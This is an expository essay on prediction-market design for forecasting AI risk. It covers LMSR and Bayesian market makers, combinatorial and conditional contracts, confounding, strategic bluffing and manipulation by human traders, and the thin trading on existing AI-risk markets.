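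As the market-making program's uncertainty falls, it narrows the gap between its buying and selling prices. In an earlier version, the uncertainty fell too far, so once the program had settled on a price, it responded extremely slowly to news. The new version checks whether its last few trades would have been more likely if its uncertainty were twice as large, and if so, doubles it.

Brahma and his co-authors compared it with an LMSR in 1,000 simulated markets on a contract worth between 0 and 100. They set *b* to 125, which gave the two market makers similar spreads. The contract's true value occasionally jumped, either by a modest amount or to a random level.

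| | Bayesian | LMSR |
|---|---|---|
| *Modest jumps* | | |
| Average profit | 2,081 | −2,457 |
| Worst loss | 9,480 | 8,662 |
| Typical distance from true value | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| *Random jumps* | | |
| Average profit | 603 | −1,898 |
| Worst loss | 50,184 | 8,384 |
| Typical distance from true value | 8.8 | 10.8 |

The Bayesian program tracked the true value more closely and made money on average, but nothing limits its losses. In its worst market with random jumps, it lost six times as much as the LMSR ever did.

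They then tested both programs on groups of 11, 9 and 17 students. A ball moved randomly around a screen, and the students traded contracts on how often it would reach the right edge before the left, and the bottom before the top. Each group traded in both markets at once, with a different program running each, and the experimenters swapped the programs between runs. This avoided comparing two groups of different ability, or one group before and after practice. The Bayesian program again produced steadier prices and made smaller losses while providing similar liquidity.

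A market on AI risk would give the program far fewer trades to learn from. The students watched new evidence arrive continuously, while ten experts might make ten trades in a month. The program uses only its last five or ten trades, which in such a market could be weeks old. It also treats traders' beliefs as scattered around a true value, which fits people watching the same ball better than experts who disagree about the future of AI. A sponsor who expects insiders to take part has particular reason to want a fixed limit on her losses.

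### Order books and market makers

A market maker greatly increases the number of trades. *Comparing Prediction Market Mechanisms* (Klingert and Meyer, 2018) cites Ken Kittlitz of Consensus Point, a company that sold prediction-market software, who reports at least ten times as many trades with an LMSR market maker as without one. His company had a commercial interest in that finding, but in Klingert and Meyer's own simulations, which modelled traders on data from a laboratory experiment, the LMSR also produced more trades than an order book, as well as less variable final prices. Which of the two was more accurate depended on the traders and the setting, and laboratory experiments have also given conflicting results.

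Prices can reach extremes more easily in an order book than under an LMSR. In an order book, one trade of a single contract can move the price from 0.10 to 0.01 if a buyer and a seller agree. Under an LMSR with *b* set to 100, a sceptic must sell 240 contracts and put 230 units at risk to move the price that far. This requirement protects the price from a careless trade, but it can also leave the price too high when a catastrophe is very unlikely.

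The largest venues use order books rather than an automated market maker such as the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Zang and colleagues report that weekly trading on prediction markets reached $2.8 billion in late 2024, mostly at order-book venues such as Polymarket and Kalshi. A firm that posts offers in an order book can choose prices at which it expects to profit, whereas an LMSR must accept every trade at the price its formula gives.

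Subsidising that much depth would also be expensive. For a $100,000 order to move a price of 50% by only one percentage point, *b* must be about 5 million, and the sponsor could then lose $3.4 million on a single question.

Zang et al. model an LMSR and an order book that offer the same contract. Suppose the contract's price is 0.50, and news is about to move the true probability to either 0.70 or 0.30. Firms in the order book post their offers before the news and cannot withdraw them. A firm offering to sell at 0.60 would lose money to informed traders if the probability rose, so firms sell only at 0.70 or more and, for the same reason, buy only at 0.30 or less.

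The informed traders therefore trade with the LMSR. If the news is good, they buy until its price reaches 0.70. With *b* at 100 and no fees, they pay 51.1 for contracts worth 59.3, and the sponsor loses 8.2 on average. Uninformed customers then arrive and pay more than the new probability justifies. The firms sell to them at a markup and hold the other side until the contract resolves. The LMSR also sells to some of them, which recovers part of its loss.

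Data from Polymarket fit the model's account of how the firms make money. The data cover 738,393 trades, made over about a day, on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise or fall in the next five minutes. Established market makers earned 91% of their profit when contracts resolved and the rest from trading beforehand. But none of these markets had an automated market maker, so the data cannot be used to test whether informed traders would prefer one. The model also does not let firms revise their offers as news arrives, although the ability to do so is one of the main advantages of a real order book. Zang and his co-authors say that their results do not rank the two systems.

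Even so, the analysis helps to explain why a small group may need a subsidy when Polymarket does not. A public venue attracts people who overpay, and the firms that keep the order book full profit from their losses. An expert panel has few such people, so a sponsor has to provide that money by deliberately taking a loss.

She could let the experts use both systems. Hanson points out that an LMSR can accept limit orders, which spend up to a given amount to stop the price from crossing a chosen level. In Zang and colleagues' model, however, a deeper LMSR takes customers from the order book, and beyond a certain depth the firms leave. That would matter to a venue with thousands of traders, but in a market of ten the order book would probably be empty anyway.

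## Trading on combinations and conditional probabilities

Priya, one of the ten experts, has studied what AI systems do when nobody checks their work. She believes there is a 40% chance of a $10 billion incident (event A) if an automated AI researcher arrives by the end of 2028 (event C). She has no idea whether C will happen.

A plain contract on A does little for her. Suppose the market gives C a 30% chance and A a 10% chance, and she accepts its estimate that A has about a 6% chance without C. If C's true probability is 50%, her view implies 23% for A, so she should buy. If C's true probability is 10%, her view implies 9%, so she should sell.

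Many specialists are in her position, because studying how one event leads to another is different from predicting the first. *The Policy Analysis Market* (Polk, Hanson and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of an expert on Jordan. He may know how the length of Iraqi resistance to US military policy would affect the stability of Jordan's monarchy, without knowing much about US military policy.

### Raising one conditional probability

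An automated market maker can let Priya bet only on the link between A and C. It needs a joint distribution, which here means a price for each of four states. The first column of the table gives the prices before she trades. The probability of A given C is the price of "A and C" divided by the price of C, or 0.06/0.30 = 20%.

| | Before | After raising A given C to 40% | After buying "A and C" up to 0.12 |
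|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| C without A | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.225 |
| A without C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.037 |
| Neither | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.618 |
| *A (two states)* | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.157 |
| *C (two states)* | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.345 |

When Priya raises the probability of A given C to 40%, the prices of the two states with C change, but their total stays at 0.30. The two states without C keep their prices. The price of A rises from 0.10 to 0.16 because one of its two states, the one with C, has become more expensive.

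Under the LMSR with *b* at 100, she gains 69.3 if A and C both happen, loses 28.8 if C happens without A, and breaks even if C does not happen. Buying "A and C" is a poor substitute because it would raise the price of C to 0.345 (last column), although she knows nothing about C. Hanson notes that among market scoring rules, only the logarithmic one ensures that bets on A given C never change the price of C.

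The expected reward for such a bet depends on how likely the condition is. If Priya is right, she can expect to gain 10.5 when C happens. Her overall expected gain is 3.1 if C has a 30% chance of happening, but it would be only 0.3 if that chance were 3%. A sponsor who wants to know what would follow from a very unlikely event therefore has to set a much larger *b*.

### One market maker or several

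The next day, Daniel reads about progress towards automated research and raises C from 30% to 50%. The market maker keeps the probability of A given C at 40% and of A without C at 5.7%, so A rises from 16% to 22.9% even though nobody has traded it. If Priya had never traded, the same news would have raised A only from 10% to 12.9%. Her knowledge affects the forecast when it becomes relevant, even if she isn't there. If C then happens, A moves to 40% immediately.

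Separate market makers for A, C and "A and C" would not adjust their prices to each other's trades in this way. A buyer could push "A and C" up to 0.12 while A stayed at 0.10, even though "A and C" cannot be more likely than A. A trader could then buy A at 0.10, sell "A and C" at 0.12, and gain at least 0.02 per pair whatever happened. Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock (2012), in *A Tractable Combinatorial Market Maker Using Constraint Generation*, describe this weakness at Intrade, an Irish prediction market. Intrade ran separate markets on whether Mitt Romney would win Iowa and whether he would sweep the first five primaries, including Iowa, and nothing in its system stopped the price of a sweep from exceeding the price of an Iowa win.

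Traders who correct inconsistent prices earn money for doing arithmetic, without adding any knowledge about the world. In a group of ten traders, perhaps nobody would bother, and the sponsor would be left with two forecasts that cannot both be right.

Combining the questions does not require a larger subsidy. With *n* yes/no questions and an even start, each of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> states has the same price, and the sponsor can lose at most

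*b* × ln(2<sup>*n*</sup>) = *b* × *n* × ln 2.

With *b* at 100, the sponsor can lose at most 208 on three questions, 693 on ten and 2,079 on thirty, the same as with separate markets that each start at 50%. If she sets the starting prices from her own beliefs, her expected loss can be slightly smaller with one market maker than with separate ones. At the first column's prices, she would expect to lose at most 91.4 with one market maker for A and C, compared with 93.6 with two, because part of what traders reveal about C also informs the price of A.

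### Thirty questions and a billion states

The obstacle is computation. Thirty yes/no questions have about 1.07 billion possible combinations of answers. Storing a price for each combination takes 8.6 gigabytes at eight bytes per price, and the program needs another table of the same size for each trader's holdings. With ten experts, the total is about 95 gigabytes, which a large server can hold. Forty questions would require about a thousand times as much memory.

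A formula might replace the table in some cases, but probably not all. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, proved that exact LMSR pricing is #P-hard, even when each bet combines only two events. #P problems involve counting the solutions to a puzzle, which can be much harder than finding one.

The proof uses the market maker to count the states that make a set of statements true. Given *N* events and *k* statements such as "A happens or C doesn't", a trader buys *b* × *N* × ln 2 contracts on each statement. In the LMSR's formula, each purchase multiplies the weight of every state in which that statement is true by 2<sup>*N*</sup>, so a state that makes all *k* statements true has a weight of 2<sup>*kN*</sup>. If there is at least one such state, the states that make any statement false have a combined weight of less than 2<sup>*kN*</sup>. Dividing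 the total weight by 2<sup>*kN*</sup> and rounding down therefore gives the number of states that make every statement true. A fast way to calculate prices would also be a fast way to count these states, and computer scientists doubt that one exists.

As with matching orders, this is a worst case. An organiser can avoid it by limiting which links the market records, or by accepting prices that are only approximately consistent.

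### A network of direct links

A Bayesian network is a diagram of the direct links between questions, with a small table of probabilities for each question. Suppose the organiser draws one arrow from C to A and another from C to B, the licensing law, but none between A and B. She is assuming that once people know whether C happened, learning about B wouldn't change their forecast of A. The tables then contain five numbers in total. For thirty questions with at most two arrows into each, 120 numbers can replace the billion prices.

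After Daniel's trade, C is at 50%. Suppose the law, B, has a 40% chance if C happens and a 20% chance if it does not, which puts B at 30%. Ruth learns that a licensing bill has gained important support and raises B to 50%. The program then updates the probabilities of the events connected to B by arrows.

1. In states with the law, C has a probability of 0.20/0.30 = 67%. In states without it, C has a probability of 0.30/0.70 = 43%.
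2. With the law now at 50%, C is the average of the two, or 55%.
3. A rises from 22.9% to 24.5%, because C has become more likely.

*Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012), by Sun, Hanson and colleagues, describes a method for doing this in large networks. They belonged to the George Mason University group that ran DAGGRE, a forecasting project funded by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Their program sorts the questions into overlapping clusters, here A with C and B with C. When a trade changes the probabilities in one cluster, the program uses the new probability of the shared question to update the next.

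The size of the largest cluster affects the program's speed far more than the number of questions does. In tests on random networks of 30 to 960 questions, the program easily handled clusters of about ten but slowed noticeably at about twenty. In a simulated market with 37 questions, each update took 0.3 seconds, and the market rejected 4% of trades when they arrived at eight a minute, a rate ten experts would rarely reach.

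The program also calculates the most each trader could lose, which can greatly reduce deposits. Suppose that at the original prices, Priya raises A given C from 20% to 40% and lowers A without C from 5.7% to 3%. She could lose 28.8 on the first bet and 64.4 on the second. Since C either happens or doesn't, she can lose only one of them, so a deposit of 64.4 is enough. A simpler system would require the sum, 93.2. *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Sun, Laskey and colleagues, 2014) later made this calculation more efficient by building each trader's record from her own trades.

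The network's drawback is that it restricts which opinions people can express. If Ruth thinks the law would make A less likely even when C happens, she has no number to change, because the organiser drew no arrow between B and A. Adding that arrow puts all three questions in a single cluster, and with too many arrows the original computing problem returns. Hanson also warns that changing the diagram can hurt earlier traders, because someone who has bet on a link may find it hard to undo the bet once the link is gone.

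### Removing contradictions as they appear

Approximate prices are risky for the sponsor. If traders find a pattern in the errors, Hanson warns, they can turn her into a "money pump". The method that Dudík, Lahaie and Pennock developed limits that risk. It runs many small markets, each with exact prices, and lets the program itself profit from the contradictions between them:

1. The program starts with a separate LMSR market for each question. When somebody first asks for a bet on A and C together, it opens another market on their four combinations.
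2. It keeps a list of rules that any set of probabilities must obey. For example, "A and C" plus "A without C" must equal A.
3. After a trade, it looks for prices that break a rule. It buys where the contract is too cheap and sells where it is too expensive.

Suppose that Priya raises A given C to 40% in the four-way market. Prices there now imply 0.16 for A, while the separate market on A still shows 0.10. With *b* at 100 in both, the program buys 27 contracts on A in the separate market and sells 27 in the four-way market, which brings both prices to 0.127. The two trades guarantee a gain of 0.8, which reduces the sponsor's loss. They also move C in the four-way market from 0.30 to 0.282, so the program next corrects the mismatch with the separate market on C.

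The price of A therefore ends up near 0.13, whereas a single exact market maker would have set it at 0.16, because the separate market on A dampens the effect of Priya's trade. With many questions, there are also too many rules to check them all, so the program searches for the ones that prices violate most, and it can miss some. The sponsor's loss still has a fixed limit.

Dudík and colleagues tested the method on more than 300,000 probability estimates that 16,000 people had given before the 2008 US presidential election. Their simulation treated each estimate as a trader with a fixed budget, who bought until the price matched the estimate or the money ran out. In a test covering ten US states, forecasts from the linked markets were clearly more accurate than those from separate markets unless budgets were tiny. They were also about as accurate as forecasts from an exact LMSR by the log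 score, and more accurate by a quadratic score. But the simulated traders never learned from prices or chose what to bet on, so the test provides little evidence about how people would use such a market.

### Combination markets in practice

The Policy Analysis Market was an early attempt to build a market for trading on combinations of events. Net Exchange, a company that designed trading systems, developed it for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Traders would have bet on five features of each major Middle Eastern country, such as its civil stability, and on five global measures, including US military deaths. They would also have been able to propose contracts on short-term events. Traders would have been anonymous to everyone except a bank.

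Its designers expected a thin market even with 10,000 traders, because so many combinations were possible. After a laboratory comparison, they chose an automated market maker, which could work with any number of people. According to Polk and colleagues, live trading was due to begin in September 2003. In late July, US senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked the project as a way to bet on terrorism and assassination, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. The market therefore provides no evidence about accuracy. A public market on A could draw similar attacks, because it would pay some people after a disaster.

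In *A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections*, Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues (2013) describe WiseQ, a play-money game that used their method in 2012. Its 437 active traders made 3,137 trades on 514 different predictions. Of those predictions, 261 had only one trader each, so an order book would have had nobody to match with those traders. Nearly all of the traders bet on single presidential results, and about a third bet on a combination of them.

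The game produced forecasts that ordinary polls and markets did not offer. On 4 October, it put Romney's chance of becoming president at 17%, or 41% if he won Ohio. Its forecasts for pairs of states were also more accurate than those the researchers derived from a leading forecaster's single-state probabilities using two simple rules. The comparison covered 1,275 pairs, but they all came from one election, so they amount to far fewer independent tests.

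SciCast grew out of DAGGRE but was much larger and covered science and technology. In *SciCast*, Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report more than 10,000 users, about 800 questions and about 200 forecasts a day, which averages to one forecast per question every four days. Most users played for points. Small payments for activity produced large spikes in forecasting, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect.

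According to IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events*, SciCast beat accuracy benchmarks by up to 40%. That figure is the best case, and it comes from the agency that funded the project. It also covers the whole market, so it does not show how much linking questions helped. By January 2016, SciCast had lost its main IARPA funding and was on hiatus.

### Choosing which questions to link

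Thirty questions form 435 pairs, too many for ten people to give considered views on how each pair is linked. The organiser needs a few questions whose answers would change the forecast for A.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested a way to find such questions in *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters (people with excellent records on general forecasting questions) and asked which earlier events would most change each person's estimate of the risk from AI. In a conditional tree, the forecast splits at each of these events, with one probability if it happens and another if it does not. The interviews produced 75 questions, including the shutdown question that Manifold later used.

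Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, given different answers to the questions. The researchers used these estimates to calculate how informative each question was. Among questions due to resolve in 2030, the average question from the interviews was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

That is promising, but it rests on eight people's beliefs about how they would change their minds, and nobody can yet check whether the chosen events predict extinction. The amount of information may also be small, since it is nine times a very small amount.

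An organiser can make a similar calculation from market prices. Before Ruth's trade, A is at 22.9%. Learning the answer to C would move it to 40% or 5.7%, but learning whether the law had passed would move it only to 28.6% or 20.4%. Measured by average relative entropy, C is about 24 times as informative about A as the law is. If the experts have time to research only one of the two, they should choose C.

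### Why a conditional price does not show a law's effect

Hanson hoped that markets could estimate the consequences of a decision, such as the chance of war if a particular person became president. He argued that such estimates can give "relatively direct advice" on what to choose. A legislator might therefore compare the price of A given the licensing law with its price given no law.

In the network, those prices are 28.6% and 20.4%. The organiser drew no arrow from the law to A, so the law has no effect on A in this model. The prices differ because C makes both the law and a disaster more likely, since lawmakers respond to the same progress in AI that creates the danger. This is confounding, in which a common cause makes two events move together, and it makes the law appear to increase the risk of a disaster.

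Confounding can even make a helpful law look harmful. Suppose the law cuts the risk of A by a quarter, whether or not C happens.

| Probability of A | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| If C happens | 30% | 40% |
| If C does not happen | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Conditional price | 21.4% | 20.4% |
| If the law were independent of C | 17.1% | 22.9% |

The conditional price is higher with the law because C has a 67% chance in states where the law passes and only a 43% chance where it does not. The traders have correctly estimated how often disasters occur in futures with the law, but the legislator needs to know what the law would change.

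Since C is one of the questions in this market, she could compare the price of A given "C and the law" (30%) with its price given "C without the law" (40%). The difference shows the law's benefit. But this works only for common causes the organiser has listed. Public alarm, or a secret test result that officials have seen, could also affect both the law and the risk. Each added condition makes the bets less likely to count, so traders have less to gain from getting them right.

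The proposed remedy is to make some decisions at random. Suppose a government agreed to a 5% chance that a lottery would decide whether to pass the law, and all bets on A given the law or given no law were void unless the lottery decided. The lottery would be just as likely to pick the law whether or not AI was advancing quickly. The two prices would then be 17.1% and 22.9%, and the difference would be the law's effect.

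Because 95% of the bets would be void, *b* would have to be twenty times as large to offer the same expected reward, and the sponsor's maximum loss would grow with it. Few governments would also be willing to decide at random whether to pass a licensing law. Smaller decisions are more suitable. A regulator could randomly choose 20 of 40 similar AI systems for an extra inspection, and the experts could trade on how many incidents each group would have.

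## How informed traders can withhold or distort information

The LMSR rewards honesty from an expert who trades only once, but most experts can trade again. An expert who plans to do so may earn more by withholding information at first, or by misleading other traders and then profiting from their mistakes.

### Waiting and bluffing

Suppose two obstacles stand in the way of an automated AI researcher (C). Current systems lose track of long projects, and running enough of them takes more computing power than any company has. Ruth knows from unpublished tests whether the first obstacle is gone, and Daniel knows from chip orders whether the second is. Each obstacle independently has a 50% chance of being gone. C has an 80% chance if both are gone and a 10% chance otherwise, so the price starts at 0.275. As before, *b* is 100.

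Ruth's tests went badly, so she knows that C has a 10% chance. She can trade before Daniel and again after him, and he takes her first trade at face value. She has three options:

- **Honesty.** She sells until the price is 0.10 and expects to gain 9. Daniel has nothing to add.
- **Waiting.** Daniel trades on his own news, moving the price to 0.45 if it is good and 0.10 if it is bad. Ruth then corrects any error and expects to gain 15.
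- **Bluffing.** She buys until the price is 0.45, as if her tests had gone well, at an expected loss of 20. If Daniel has good news, he raises the price to 0.80, and she sells until it is back at 0.10. If he has bad news, he lowers it to 0.10 himself. Her second trade earns 57 on average, for a total gain of 37.

Until Ruth returns, anyone who reads the price may see 80% for an event that has a 10% chance.

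Daniel would not stay so trusting. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) analyses a similar game, in which an event happens only if two coins both land heads. Alice sees one coin and trades first and third, while Bob sees the other and trades second. In her first trade, Alice must either be honest or trade as if she had heads. If the coins are fair, then in one equilibrium she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. When she trades as if she had heads, Bob therefore puts the chance that she has heads at only 75%. Her last trade is honest, because she has no later trade to profit from, so the price ends up correct. Bluffing in this game therefore only delays the information, as long as Alice returns to make that last trade.

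### Substitutes and complements

Ruth's bluff is profitable because her news and Daniel's are complements, meaning that they are worth more together than separately. Averaged over good and bad news, each trader could earn 8.2 by trading on their own news alone, for a total of 16.3. Moving the price to reflect both pieces of news would earn 21.9.

Traders' information can also overlap. Suppose instead that C depends on whether one new training method works, and that the chance of this was 50% before testing. Ruth and Daniel have each run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, and Ruth's was positive. The results are substitutes, because each reveals part of what the other would. The table shows what Ruth can expect to earn if Daniel trusts her first trade.

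| Ruth's first move | Two separate obstacles | Two tests of one method |
|---|---|---|
| Honest trade | 9 | 19 |
| Wait | 15 | 13 |
| Bluff | 37 | −8 |

With two tests of the same method, waiting lets Daniel collect much of the profit first, so she should trade at once.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for any finite number of traders, honest trading is the only equilibrium when traders' signals are independent once the outcome is fixed, as with separate tests of the same fact. But when the signals are unconditionally independent and jointly determine the outcome, as votes determine an election, honest trading is generally not an equilibrium if anyone can trade twice. If the number of trades is unlimited in this second case, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information after finitely many trades.

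*Informational Substitutes* (2017) extends the result beyond these two patterns. If signals are strong substitutes under the market's scoring rule, traders rush to reveal them in every equilibrium, but if they are strong complements, traders delay revealing them as long as possible.

In a market on AI risk, traders probably have more reason to withhold information on some questions than on others. Experts who test the same AI model hold overlapping evidence about what it can do. Whether a licensing law passes depends on separate decisions by legislators, companies and officials, so people who each know about one of these decisions have more reason to wait before trading than the testers do. Most real evidence is a mix of overlapping and separate information, and an organiser will rarely know which kind dominates.

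### When the price still reaches the right answer

In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) proved that even if traders act strategically, the price of a "separable" contract converges in every equilibrium, as trading nears its end, to the value they would give it if they pooled their information. Roughly, a contract is separable if, for any shared beliefs that leave its value uncertain, at least one trader might hold information that changes its expected value. The result holds whether the traders' pieces of information are substitutes, complements or neither.

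A contract that pays in only one state is separable, so the price of a contract on both obstacles being gone would converge even if Ruth bluffed. Contracts that pay in several states may not be separable. Suppose a contract pays if exactly one of two AI companies has an automated researcher by the end of 2028, and each company has an independent 50% chance. Ruth knows the answer for one company and Daniel knows it for the other. Whatever Ruth knows, the contract is worth 0.50 to her because Daniel's company still has a 50% chance from her point of view, and the same is true for Daniel. The price stays at 0.50, although together they know whether the contract will pay.

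In *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements*, Kong (2023) calls such a state a false consensus, in which everyone agrees but the agreement leaves out part of what they know. She links it to complementary information. An organiser might mistake it for confirmation, since a price that nobody wants to change looks settled.

Ostrovsky's theorem also depends on assumptions that ten experts would find hard to meet. It assumes risk-neutral traders who share a common prior, play an equilibrium, and have infinitely many chances to trade before the market closes. Ostrovsky also shows that in markets with a finite number of rounds, the last price approaches the right one as the number of rounds grows, but with several strategic traders this requires an extra condition on how they behave. Ten people who each trade once a month until the end of 2028 are far from that limit.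 The theorem also doesn't establish how accurate the price is before the market closes, and a government that needs a forecast in 2027 would have to rely on one of those earlier prices.

Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable contracts can fail to pool information if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity. For example, an expert who can say only that A has a 5% to 20% chance, and who judges each bet by its worst case, will buy below 0.05, sell above 0.20 and not trade between those prices. The organiser's starting price can therefore affect how much information traders reveal, as they also found in their experiment.

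Further research by the traders may help a market pool their information. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) models traders who can buy new signals in every period. As the cost of signals falls, nearly all contracts come to pool information, whatever the traders knew at the start. A sponsor could therefore pay for tests that any of the experts may request, although some evidence about AI in 2030 can't be bought.

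### Manipulation and who corrects it

Ruth bluffs to make money in the market, whereas a manipulator accepts losses there to influence someone who uses the price, such as a legislator considering a licensing law.

In a chapter of *Information Markets*, edited by Hahn and Tetlock (2006), Hanson argues that manipulators, who trade to distort prices, need not make prices less accurate. Because manipulators trade for reasons unrelated to the truth, other traders can profit from their losses, so they trade more heavily against them and spend more effort on research. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which the manipulators' average target price has no effect on the market price, because other traders allow for it. In the model, more uncertainty about the target can improve accuracy by making informed trading more profitable.

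Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested price manipulation in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. Participants traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half knew one amount it would not pay, and the rest knew the other, so together they had enough information to identify the true value. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that depended on the median price, which gave them a reason to push it up. They bid more, but the other traders changed the prices at which they would accept a trade. The market price was about as accurate as in sessions without manipulators.

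That defence depended on people who could recognise a wrong price. Half the participants held each clue, whereas on a narrow question about AI only one or two of the ten experts may know the subject. Suppose a campaigner wants A to look more likely and buys until its price rises from 0.10 to 0.40. With *b* at 100, he puts 41 units at risk. If the true probability was 10%, he loses 23 units on average, which is a small sum to spend on influencing a law.

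Sceptics would have to risk 139 units to bring the price back to 0.10. If each will risk at most 20, that takes seven of them, and two could lower the price only to 0.27. A price that has been pushed down is easier to correct. If someone sells until A falls from 0.10 to 0.03, a single expert can restore it by risking 7.5.

The two knowledgeable experts must also be confident that the campaigner is not acting on secret evidence. Hahn and Tetlock warn in their introduction that prices may not be useful when one or two people hold most of the information. Hanson and Oprea's argument relies on profits attracting more informed traders, but a panel with a fixed membership cannot add traders, and its members may lack the time or access to learn more.

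*Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) reports experiments in which managers used market prices to make decisions. When manipulators were in the market, managers made too little use of the information in prices. The mere suspicion of manipulation also led managers to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating.

### Secrets, influence and reputation

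Confidentiality rules keep some AI company staff from trading, so the market price doesn't reflect any unpublished results that only they know. If they do trade, the price change can reveal confidential information. For example, competitors could infer from a jump in C from 0.30 to 0.60 that an experiment had succeeded.

Company staff may also advise the sponsor or speak in public. An engineer who plans to buy contracts on C has a reason to keep good news quiet until she has bought them, and then to spread or exaggerate it.

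Some experts can influence the event they are forecasting. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) models two people, Alice and Bob, who may trade on an outcome and then help decide it by voting. If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice predicts his vote and the price reflects the expected outcome. If he is likely to trade, she sets a price that lets them collude and split the profit. In one case with a quadratic scoring rule, a chance of about 5% that Bob will trade is enough to produce collusion. Two board members would face a similar temptation if they could trade on their company's release date before voting on it.

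Sabotage for profit seems to be rare. The closest case Hanson found was Roger Duronio, an employee of the stockbroker PaineWebber. In 2002 he set off malicious code in 1,000 of the company's computers after spending $20,000 on options that would pay if its share price fell. The attack did $3 million of damage, but the share price did not fall and he was soon caught. Hanson notes that prediction markets usually involve too little money to reward sabotage, but that small projects are easier for one person to influence. Nobody would cause a $10 billion disaster to win a few hundred dollars on A, but an engineer might hold back a result for a week so that it missed a deadline.

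Other experts have an interest in the price because it can affect their reputations. Someone who has publicly put A at 65% may not want a market with her name on it to show 8%, and a company executive may not want it to show 40%. Other traders can allow for these experts' views if they know them, but a hidden interest is harder to correct for, especially when the person who has it is also the main authority on the question.

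### Remedies and what they cost

Chen and his co-authors propose reducing the payment for later trades. If payments fall by half between Ruth's first trade and her second, her bluff earns 8.7 instead of 37, slightly less than the 9.3 she would earn by being honest. They show that with such discounting, the price converges to the fully informed one in every equilibrium when there are two traders with independent signals, under a condition on how complementary the signals are. But experts also earn less for genuine news that arrives late. If payments halved every month, a correction in the seventh month would earn 1/64 as much as the same trade at the start.

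A random closing time has a similar effect on Ruth. If the market has an even chance of closing before she can return, her bluff again earns 8.7 on average. But if she bluffs anyway, the market may close at the false price. Random closing also suits a one-week forecasting round better than a contract whose price should keep reflecting news until 2030.

In a single sealed batch, Ruth can't wait for Daniel's trade or mislead him, but the two also can't learn from each other. If both obstacles to C were gone, Ruth and Daniel would each estimate 45%, and neither would know enough to bid up to 0.80. Several batches would let them combine their knowledge, but Ruth could then bluff in one batch and profit in the next.

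Position limits restrict both manipulators and the traders who correct them. A limit on losses favours traders who push up the price of an unlikely event. If nobody may risk more than 20 units, one buyer can raise A from 0.10 to 0.26, and it takes five sceptics to reverse the trade. A limit on contracts treats the two sides more evenly. If nobody may trade more than 50 contracts, one buyer can raise A only to 0.155, and one sceptic can reverse the trade, although the sceptic must risk 44 units and the buyer only 6.

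Hanson suggests limiting each person's trades according to what they already stand to gain from a project's success. Suppose an employee would gain at least $200 in professional reputation if a project finished on time, and her employer thinks a $100 incentive is enough to keep her from sabotaging it. She could pay $50 for a contract that pays $100 if the project is late, and would still be at least $100 better off if it finished on time than if it was late. People with no such stake could receive a bonus for success and trade that away instead. The limit depends on the value of the reputation gain, which an organiser can only guess.

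Anonymity lets experts trade against their public position or their employer's interests. It also hides motives that other traders need to take into account, and makes sabotage harder to investigate. The organiser could keep a private record of who made each trade, but in a group of ten, people will often guess who moved the price on a specialised question.

Disclosure of holdings helps the sponsor judge an expert's advice. For example, the sponsor would know that an engineer who predicts rapid progress has bought 200 contracts on C. But disclosure also exposes her trading to an employer or to colleagues who may resent a bet against their work. Hanson's fallback is to bar some potential advisers from trading. If only one person understands a particular obstacle to C, the sponsor may then have to choose between her advice and her trades.

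## Who trades on AI risk, and how more trade can be supplied

A market open to everyone can attract fewer traders than a panel of ten. By February 2026, only six people had traded on Manifold's question about whether AI will be blamed for 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035, though the page showed a probability of 73%. Their trades totaled 904 mana, the site's play money, less than the 1,000 mana Manifold offers each newcomer.

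### How thin the existing markets are

Other questions have attracted between a few dozen and about a thousand traders. In the table, the figures on human extinction come from Accrue's *Manifold Markets* and *Manifold Creator*, and those on the 2025 bill come from Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*. The survey question is Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*.

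| Question | Venue | Date of figures | Traders | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wipes out humanity before 2030 | Manifold | June 2026 | 1,105 | 7.3 million mana |
| AI wipes out humanity before 2100 | Manifold | June 2026 | 814 | 4.2 million mana |
| AI incident costs $1 billion or 100 lives | Manifold | July 2025 | 70 | 3,945 mana |
| Experts in the next survey give extremely bad outcomes more than 5% | Manifold | May 2026 | 49 | 3,300 mana |
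| US enacts an AI safety bill in 2025 | Polymarket | Closed | 499 | $110,000 |
| US prosecutors charge an AI with a crime before 2027 | Polymarket | June 2026 | 206 | $35,639 |

Play-money volume is a poor measure of interest, so the heavy trading on the two extinction questions is weak evidence that people care about them. Accrue's list of Manifold's largest markets includes two whose only question was how much people would trade on them. They reached 13.9 million and 10.0 million mana with 51 and 77 traders.

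On Polymarket, the question about criminal charges had $15,543 of liquidity, the money behind standing offers. A newer question on a US safety bill had $12,500 on 25 April 2026, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*. Nobody had traded on it in the previous 24 hours, yet its displayed probability had risen by half a point that day and by ten points in a week. The displayed probability presumably follows the standing offers, so one person can move it by reposting an offer.

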